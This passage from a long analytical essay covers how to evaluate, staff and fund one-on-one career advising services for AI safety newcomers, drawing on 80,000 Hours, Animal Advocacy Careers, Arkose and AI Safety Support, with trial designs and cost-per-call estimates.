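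The commenter suggested estimating how far drop-out could have shifted the result, and cited a method that Lee published in 2009. The analyst discards replies from the group that answered more often until both groups have the same response rate, first choosing replies to make the call's effect look as unfavourable as possible, then as favourable as possible. In the example, the analyst discards 12 of the 72 replies from invited people. If all 12 had new roles, 6 of the remaining 60 did, or 10%. If none of the 12 had new roles, 18 of the remaining 60 did, or 30%. The control group's rate is 15%, so the call's effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 5 percentage points to an increase of 15.

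Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed Animal Advocacy Careers' data with different methods. It found effects of a similar size, but none were statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers then ran further analyses, which left it somewhat reassured that its services were responsible for the effects. The trial was too small for the lack of significance to show that calls are useless. Even if everyone had answered, it would have had only about a 37% chance of detecting a rise in new roles from 10% to 20%.

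The apology email is another problem. 80,000 Hours' head of advising says a refusal discouraged him. If the email discourages people in the control group, some of the gap between the groups may come from that harm rather than from the calls.

The result also may not carry over to alignment. A newcomer who wants a technical research job may need a year of study before anyone will interview them, so a six-month survey could miss the benefit of a good call. But an adviser in a field with more money and more vacancies may have more to offer.

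Research on career guidance in general makes some benefit plausible. Stumpe's *Charity Evaluation Animal Advocacy Careers* (2024) cites a review of nine studies with 1,433 school students, in which guidance improved career-related outcomes by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. Another review found an improvement of about a third of a standard deviation. But the outcomes were mostly things like how decided or confident people felt about their careers, and the guidance included training programmes as well as conversations.

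### What 80,000 Hours measures

80,000 Hours has far more callers than Animal Advocacy Careers but no control group. In its yearly figures, callers' average rating for usefulness is always close to 6 out of 7. A service can use ratings to notice that one adviser's calls are going badly or that a new format annoys people, but not to find out whose career changed. A caller whose adviser finds a serious flaw in their plan may rate the call a 4 and benefit much more than someone who has already accepted a safety job, enjoys an hour of agreement and gives it a 7.

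80,000 Hours also reports on its advising page that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed their career plans to something higher-impact. The first figure is good evidence that people don't regret the hour, which matters when a service asks strangers for their time.

The 76% is closer to what a funder wants to know, but people often apply for advice because they are already thinking about a change. If 60% of them would have changed their plans without a call, the call accounts for only 16 of the 76 percentage points. The share who would have changed anyway might be 30% or 70%, and 80,000 Hours can't find out by asking only the people it spoke to. Some of the changed plans will also never lead to jobs.

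80,000 Hours has tried to deal with this by scoring each plan change. According to the notes to its December 2018 review, staff put each change in a bucket worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely the change was without 80,000 Hours and how much it raised the person's impact. Scores could be negative. Staff added the scores together, so two changes worth 10 and one worth 1 made 21 points.

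80,000 Hours gave a score of 100 when someone moved into a promising job in one of its priority areas, in significant part because of the organisation. Someone with roughly a 10% chance of getting that far would score 10. For the most valuable changes, staff interviewed the person, wrote a case study and usually asked people in the field to estimate the value. They lowered the score if the person didn't follow through.

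Caleb, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, applied for advice in 2017. He already wanted to reduce existential risk, and his adviser helped him look at options abroad. He went on to a master's in security studies at Georgetown University, and thought there was less than a 50% chance that he would have been on that path without the advice. His account is useful because he says what he might have done instead, which was to take a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or stay in government, but the estimate is still his own guess.

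Most of the changes that 80,000 Hours scored highly also followed several years of contact, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one session. For example, Habiba Islam attended its first presentation in 2011 and pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000. In 2018, 80,000 Hours and one of its founders separately encouraged her to apply for a job at Oxford University. She decided to work there after more conversations and several podcast episodes.

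Credit is hard to divide even when everyone agrees on the facts. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Sally, who makes a change worth 50 units after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one. If she needed both groups, each can claim all 50 units, for a total of 100. If either group's help would have been enough, neither gets any credit because she would have made the change without it. A newcomer who takes a BlueDot course, talks to 80,000 Hours and gets an introduction from a friend could easily be counted in both organisations' results or in neither.

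According to Stumpe, 80,000 Hours admitted in 2019 that it had been "overly credulous" when people said it had permanently changed their careers. It had overestimated its effect most for people with existing ties to effective altruism, because other people were pushing them in the same direction. Many people who ask for alignment advice also have such ties.

Animal Advocacy Careers later adopted a similar method. It looks for former users with new jobs, interviews them about what they would have done otherwise, and has two people score each case. One point is roughly as good as making "a top candidate to materialize out of nowhere" and take an average job at an effective animal charity (Animal Advocacy Careers, 2022). By late 2023, the organisation had linked 22.1 placements to its calls and 31.9 to its course. After adjusting for the importance of each job and what would have happened anyway,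 it counted 14.6 for the calls and 8.4 for the course.

An adjusted placement cost about $3,100 through calls and about $6,300 through the course. In 2021 the charity had guessed the opposite, that the course was slightly better value. The later estimate isn't firm either, because it depends on subjective scores, and Stumpe recommended a written scoring guide and confidence intervals. He did the evaluation as part of a training programme at Charity Entrepreneurship, which had helped found the charity.

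Interviews can reveal how a call helped, for example that the adviser mentioned a job opening the person hadn't heard of. But if a service interviews only people who found relevant jobs, it won't hear from anyone whose adviser talked them out of a good one.

### A better test

80,000 Hours could run a much better trial without holding any extra calls. Its reviewers would accept the strongest applicants and decline the weakest as usual. They would draw lots among applicants near the acceptance line, where they are least sure whom a call would help. With 400 such applicants, 200 would get a call. Those 200 calls would equal about 15% of the calls held in 2024, and most would have gone to similar people anyway.

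Applicants should know about the lottery before they apply, so that nobody takes losing as a judgement on them. People who lose would still get whatever the service normally offers those it declines, such as its AI adviser. The trial would therefore measure what a call adds to the free alternatives, which the service needs to know when deciding whether to hire another adviser.

The service would follow everyone through public career records, such as LinkedIn profiles, staff pages and lists of grant recipients. It should ask for a profile link on the form and leave out people without one before drawing lots, so that missing profiles can't make the two groups differ. Before looking at results, it should define what counts as a new role, for instance a paid job, funded fellowship or research grant in AI safety. Someone who doesn't know who had a call would check the records after one year and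 again after two. Animal Advocacy Careers expects results to take six months to two years to appear.

If 10% of the control group and 20% of the invited group find new roles, the service would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula Ines used for her prompts. With those results in two groups of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 17 percentage points. The service would know that calls probably help, but not whether it takes six calls or 30 to produce one extra role.

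The comparison has to include everyone the service invited, including no-shows, because people who keep appointments may also be better at finding jobs. Counting no-shows makes the effect harder to detect. If a call raises the rate to 20% only for people who attend, the service needs about 230 people per group when 91% attend, as in the animal advocacy trial, and about 370 when 70% attend.

Doubling the number of new roles is also a lot to expect from an hour's conversation. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the service would need about 680 people per group, and the calls would take up half a year's capacity at 80,000 Hours. A volunteer who holds two calls a week would need two years to hold 200. Smaller services could pool their applicants if they agreed on the same definition of a new role and each randomly chose which of its own applicants got a call.

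The result would apply only to applicants near the cutoff for getting a call. Outstanding applicants might gain more from a call, or less if they already have good advice. But applicants near the cutoff are the ones who gain or lose a call when a service grows or shrinks, so they are the right people to study when deciding whether to expand or cut the service.

Public records also miss some benefits and harms. They don't show when a call rightly persuades someone to stay in their job, and some people in government don't list what they work on. The field also gains less from a new hire if someone else would have filled the role. To value each adjusted placement, Animal Advocacy Careers assumed that the person was at least 10% better than the next candidate, earned $50,000 a year and stayed for 7.5 years. Ten percent of those salaries is $37,500. If the job would otherwise have stayed empty,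 the charity would claim the full $375,000.

### When a few large successes matter most

Some people would still fund calls if a trial found almost no average effect. They argue that calls may occasionally help to produce a researcher who achieves enough to justify all the other calls, even if most people carry on as before. The plan changes 80,000 Hours has published include those of Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez, a research scientist at Anthropic.

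This could well be true, since some researchers are far more influential than others. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had given 1,000 points to only one plan change, the total it would give for ten people taking promising jobs in its priority areas. But one problem it listed was that it was hard to know whether it could reliably produce changes worth 100 points or more.

In a hypothetical service with 1,000 calls, one call is worth 1,000 points, four are worth 100 each, 40 are worth 10 each, 200 are worth one each, and the rest are worth nothing. The average is two points per call, but half of the 2,000-point total comes from one person's call.

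A trial with 200 calls has only about an 18% chance of including somebody like that person. The measured average will usually be about one point per call without such a person and about six with one, so hardly any trial of this size would get close to the true value of two. The service would need about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance of including one such person, and the control group might include one too. To detect a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, it would need about 23,500 people per group, or 18 years of calls at 80,000 Hours' 2024 rate.

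A small service therefore can't test this argument by waiting for a success. An adviser who holds 50 calls a year would expect one success every 20 years, so not having had one is almost no evidence of how well she advises. If she has one in her first month, she still shouldn't assume she will have another the next year.

The argument also makes the total depend on a single judgement about what would have happened without the call. If the scorer gave the most successful caller ten times too much credit, the average falls from two points to 1.1. A call could also, in rare cases, do serious harm, for instance by steering an exceptional researcher away from the project that would have made their name, and the service would probably never hear about it.

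Ordinary results, such as a first job, grant or fellowship, are still relevant because most careers that end up mattering a great deal include one. If calls don't lead to more of these results, a supporter of the calls has to believe that they work only for exceptional people, and should be able to explain how.

When a service claims a large success, it should publish what the person wrote on their intake form, what the adviser suggested, and when the person acted on it. Someone outside the service should then ask that person who else gave them the same advice. If Priya ends up running a major governance programme, her form will show that she was about to pay a deposit for a master's degree, and her follow-up email will show that the adviser suggested asking employers first. That wouldn't prove the call made the difference, but it would be much better evidence than her recollection ten years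 later.

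## Staffing and paying for the service

Priya's intake form can serve as evidence in ten years only if somebody still has it, and few services have lasted that long. Gertler commented on EA Forum drafts for about two and a half years, AI Safety Support ran for about three years, and Arkose held calls for 18 months. How long a service lasts depends largely on who does the work and who pays them.

### Four ways to staff a service

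80,000 Hours employs its advisers, and in its 2026 job advert it offered salaries of £105,000 to £125,000 in London and $170,000 to $205,000 in San Francisco. It expects a new adviser to know two or three parts of the field within a year, well enough to disagree credibly with senior people who work in them. Salaried advisers have a manager and colleagues to talk to after a bad call. But the organisation pays the same salary for a week with two calls as for one with 12.

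AI Safety Quest relies on volunteer navigators, whom it trains and asks for at least three hours a week for six months. They each hold one to four half-hour calls a week, or 26 to 104 in total. If training a volunteer takes an experienced navigator ten hours, that is 23 minutes of training per call for a volunteer who holds one call a week and six minutes for one who holds four. But a volunteer who holds four calls and gives only the minimum three hours has 15 minutes per call left for preparation, follow-up and keeping up with the field.

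LessWrong pays Justis, an editor, as a contractor. In 2025 the EA Forum paid him through Effective Ventures, which was also 80,000 Hours' parent charity until that April. A platform can pay a contractor for the drafts that arrive without committing to a full salary. Sharing an editor gives him steadier work, but if he leaves, both forums lose their editor at once.

Some researchers volunteer spare hours, as Saulius did when he offered to comment on posts about animal welfare. They often know the most about the subject and cost the service nothing. But they may be unavailable for a month when a paper is due, so a service that depends on them can't promise next-day replies.

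Arkose combined two of these models. Its founder, Vael Gates, worked with two operations staff in 2024 and advertised for a call specialist at $75,000 to $95,000 on a nine-month contract. Paid staff held the calls, and outside experts spoke only to callers the staff introduced. This is probably the best arrangement for a small service, because most callers don't need an expert and the few who do can still reach one.

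### How many calls an adviser holds

The four advisers at 80,000 Hours aimed to hold roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, or about six a week each. Yet in May the organisation asked for new advisers who would each hold 10 to 12 a week.

A third, still higher figure comes from an earlier hiring round, when the head of advising described a typical day as about an hour of preparation, three hours of calls and an hour of follow-up, with the rest for team projects and learning. Five such days would include 15 hour-long calls.

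Holidays explain little of the gap. If an adviser works 45 weeks a year, the pace planned for early 2026 is less than seven calls a week. Other possible reasons are that callers cancel, that the typical day may describe only days when an adviser has calls, and that advisers have other work. They also help with hiring and may take charge of outreach, evaluation or small grants.

The lower figure also fits the team's record. *Cost-effectiveness of The Introductory EA Program and 80,000 Hours’ 1-on-1 program* puts the staff time for 1,425 calls in 2022 at 5.3 full-time people. That is about five calls a week each, or 7.4 hours of staff time per call, though some of those people may not have been advisers. A new service should therefore plan for about six calls a week from a full-time adviser, and expect more only if someone else does the projects.

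Three new advisers would add about 900 calls a year at the pace of early 2026, or nearly 1,500 if each took 11 calls a week.

80,000 Hours has found it slow to recruit advisers. In its September 2025 review, it gave the staff shortage that limits its growth as one reason for automating parts of the work. In the last quarter of that year, it put three candidates, more than it had aimed for, through in-person assessments lasting several days. By its half-year update, it had signed one new adviser.

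In 2026, 80,000 Hours looked for up to three more advisers, with a deadline of 2 June. Applicants could expect interviews, a work test or a trial advising session, and another assessment lasting several days. Koehler's *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now come join us* announced eight openings, including the advising posts. The organisation offered £750 or $1,000 to anyone who introduced a successful candidate it didn't already know. In August it was hiring again, including for someone to run its headhunters' database, with a salary of £112,000 to £130,000 in London.

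80,000 Hours needs people whose judgement it trusts on calls that no manager will hear. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the organisation said in the 2025 review that it wasn't currently fundraising.

### What a session costs

The cost of a call depends on what the adviser costs, how long each call takes, and how much of the year goes on calls:

cost per call = pay × (1 + overhead) × hours per call ÷ (hours worked × share of time spent on calls)

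Suppose the adviser earns $165,000, the middle of 80,000 Hours' pay range for Washington, and works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year. Overhead covers everything else the employer pays for, such as insurance, an office and operations staff. In 2024, 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million with the equivalent of 36.81 full-time staff and contractors, which is about $282,000 each, or about $200,000 without roughly $3 million of marketing. Those amounts are about 70% and 20% more than this adviser's pay, so 40% is a reasonable guess for overhead.

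Each call takes 20 minutes of preparation, an hour of conversation and 20 minutes of follow-up, in line with the typical day above. If 15% of people don't turn up and each wastes half an hour, no-shows add about five minutes per completed call, bringing the total to about an hour and 45 minutes. An adviser who holds 300 calls a year spends 29% of her time on them. Dividing her full yearly cost of $231,000 by 300 gives about $770 per call.

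The next table changes one assumption at a time. When it changes preparation or no-shows, the total time spent on calls stays the same, so longer preparation means fewer calls.

| Assumption | Range | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $150,000 to $180,000 | $700 to $840 |
| Overhead | 20% to 70% of pay | $660 to $935 |
| Preparation | 10 to 40 minutes | $685 to $940 |
| No-shows | 5% to 30% | $745 to $825 |
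| Share of time spent on calls | 66% to 29% | $340 to $770 |

The cost of a call depends most on the share of the adviser's time spent on calls. If she held 11 calls in each working week, the cost would fall to about $470, while removing the overhead completely would only bring it down to $550. But the rest of her week has value too, because she may be finding better candidates for calls or learning enough about a field to advise people in it. If the service counts only the hour and 45 minutes, the call costs $225.

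Other estimates are similar. At $231,000 a person, the 5.3 staff of 2022 would have cost about $860 per call. In its last appeal for money, Arkose asked for $200,000 to run for a year and hold 300 to 800 more calls, or about $250 to $670 per call, not counting the money it still had. Arkose's calls were shorter and its salaries lower, but it also had to find its callers. According to its closing statement, Arkose emailed 200 to 500 machine learning professionals a week and 2.3% of them responded, or about five to 12 people.

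A senior researcher costs less than her salary suggests if the service pays her only for the calls that need her. If she earns $300,000, with the same overhead and the same hour-long call, her time costs about $410, compared with $225 for the adviser's. Somebody also has to find her and arrange the call.

The estimate for her depends most on what we assume she would otherwise have done. If an hour of her research is worth three times what her employer pays for it, the call costs about $1,200. If the call breaks up an afternoon and she loses another two hours of concentration, even the estimate based on her pay rises to nearly $880. She can avoid that loss by grouping short conversations. In an office hour with four 15-minute slots and an average of 3.2 visitors, her time costs about $73 per visitor.

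### Who pays

Donors fund these services, which are free to newcomers. Giving What We Can's *80,000 Hours* reports that philanthropic donations fund the organisation of that name, and that Longview, a grantmaker, has supported it because Longview considers it highly cost-effective. Giving What We Can doesn't evaluate charities itself, so this judgement comes only from Longview.

A large grant to an organisation with advisers may not pay for any advice. In June 2022, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $3 million grant to 80,000 Hours for marketing and advertising (Open Philanthropy, *80,000 Hours*, 2022).

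Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, pays for the site's editing out of a larger budget. By one 2026 count, it had raised $238,000 through Manifund. One donor gave $50,000 partly because Lightcone "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects". A shortfall unrelated to editing could therefore end the editor's work.

AI Safety Quest had raised $5,100 on its donation page, which advertises drop-in virtual office hours. The adviser in the example above would cost that much in one working week. Volunteers can run a service on this budget, but almost nothing is left to pay someone to recruit and train them.

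### Why AI Safety Support and Arkose closed

AI Safety Support closed because its money ran out and the person running it was exhausted. By July 2022 it had received $425,000, according to *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund each gave $200,000, and Effective Altruism Funds gave $25,000. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

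In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, JJ, who ran the organisation, wrote that lack of funding was only part of the reason for closing, and told a commenter that burnout also contributed. By then, JJ would have turned down a full grant to avoid being in charge when the next one ran out. Another commenter believed funding was the whole reason, and pointed out that a service can't easily restart once unpaid people have moved on.

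AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. A few days after the announcement, JJ learned that the fund was short of money too. It would already have rejected an application below its normal standard. A donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, assuming that the fund had plenty of money and so must have some concern about the organisation. If the fund had explained the delay, JJ could easily have corrected that assumption.

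Arkose closed for lack of funding, although it said in its appeal that several funders had told it it was close to their bar. The $200,000 it wanted was less than 2% of what 80,000 Hours spent in 2024. It had applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and to several smaller ones, but got little or no feedback. With little time before its money ran out, it decided to close rather than change its work drastically in the hope of pleasing funders.

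When a reader asked what had put funders off, Arkose guessed that funders might fear bad outreach would make senior researchers less interested in safety. Its published evidence was also limited. In its survey after first calls, 78% of respondents said the call had accelerated their involvement, but the response rate was only 52%. Arkose kept individual successes private to protect its callers, though it offered to tell potential donors more. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the funders made a mistake.

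### Keeping a service going

A service needs a second trained person before the first one leaves. In 2019, Gertler hoped that the copyeditor he was about to hire at the Centre for Effective Altruism could take on some of the draft feedback. When he left in 2021, the service stopped, although he called it "widely-demanded". He asked anyone who wanted to take over to write to the Centre, and said it might pay them. An editor who already handled one draft in ten could have kept the service running at a slower pace while the Centre looked for a replacement. For advising calls, the second person can listen to a few with the callers' permission and then hold one or two a month.

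Volunteers need a term and a limit. AI Safety Quest's six-month term gives people a natural time to stop, so its organisers can ask in month four who plans to stay and start recruiting replacements. They may need that time, since in autumn 2025 they hoped to find two new navigators by the end of October, and *Volunteer projects* still lists the organisation as seeking helpers, including a webmaster.

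A published cap on calls keeps demand from wearing volunteers out. If a volunteer gets six requests a week and holds four calls, 20 people are waiting after ten weeks, and the last of them will wait five more weeks. She can then work longer hours or disappoint people who thought they had a place. If she instead posts "16 calls a month, and the form closes when they're taken", people who miss out can look elsewhere the same day.

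Pilots also need an end date. Jen could have offered ten calls by a set date and then decided whether to continue, instead of opening her calendar to everyone. A service can also stop for good reasons and restart later. 80,000 Hours paused its headhunting in January 2021 because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective and the team was running too many programmes. It restarted headhunting in 2023, when it knew more candidates and there were more jobs to fill. Writing down the reason for stopping makes it easier to notice when that reason no longer applies.

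The service should keep records in its own account, so that they aren't lost when an adviser leaves. A successor needs each caller's question, the advice they got and any introduction or check-in the adviser promised. On the intake form, the service should ask callers whether it may pass these records on, and tell them when it will delete them. When a service closes, it should tell people whether they'll still get the check-ins they signed up for. It should also replace the booking page with a dated notice and a link to a service that is still open.

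A service that depends on grants has to apply while it still has enough money to wait for a decision. Manifund's *Find funding fast* reports that some AI safety funders decide within days and others take months. The adviser in the example costs about $19,000 a month. If a decision takes six months and closing properly takes two, the service needs about $154,000 in the bank when it applies. After three months without an answer, it should ask the funder whether the application or the funder's own budget is causing the delay, and share the reply with other donors.
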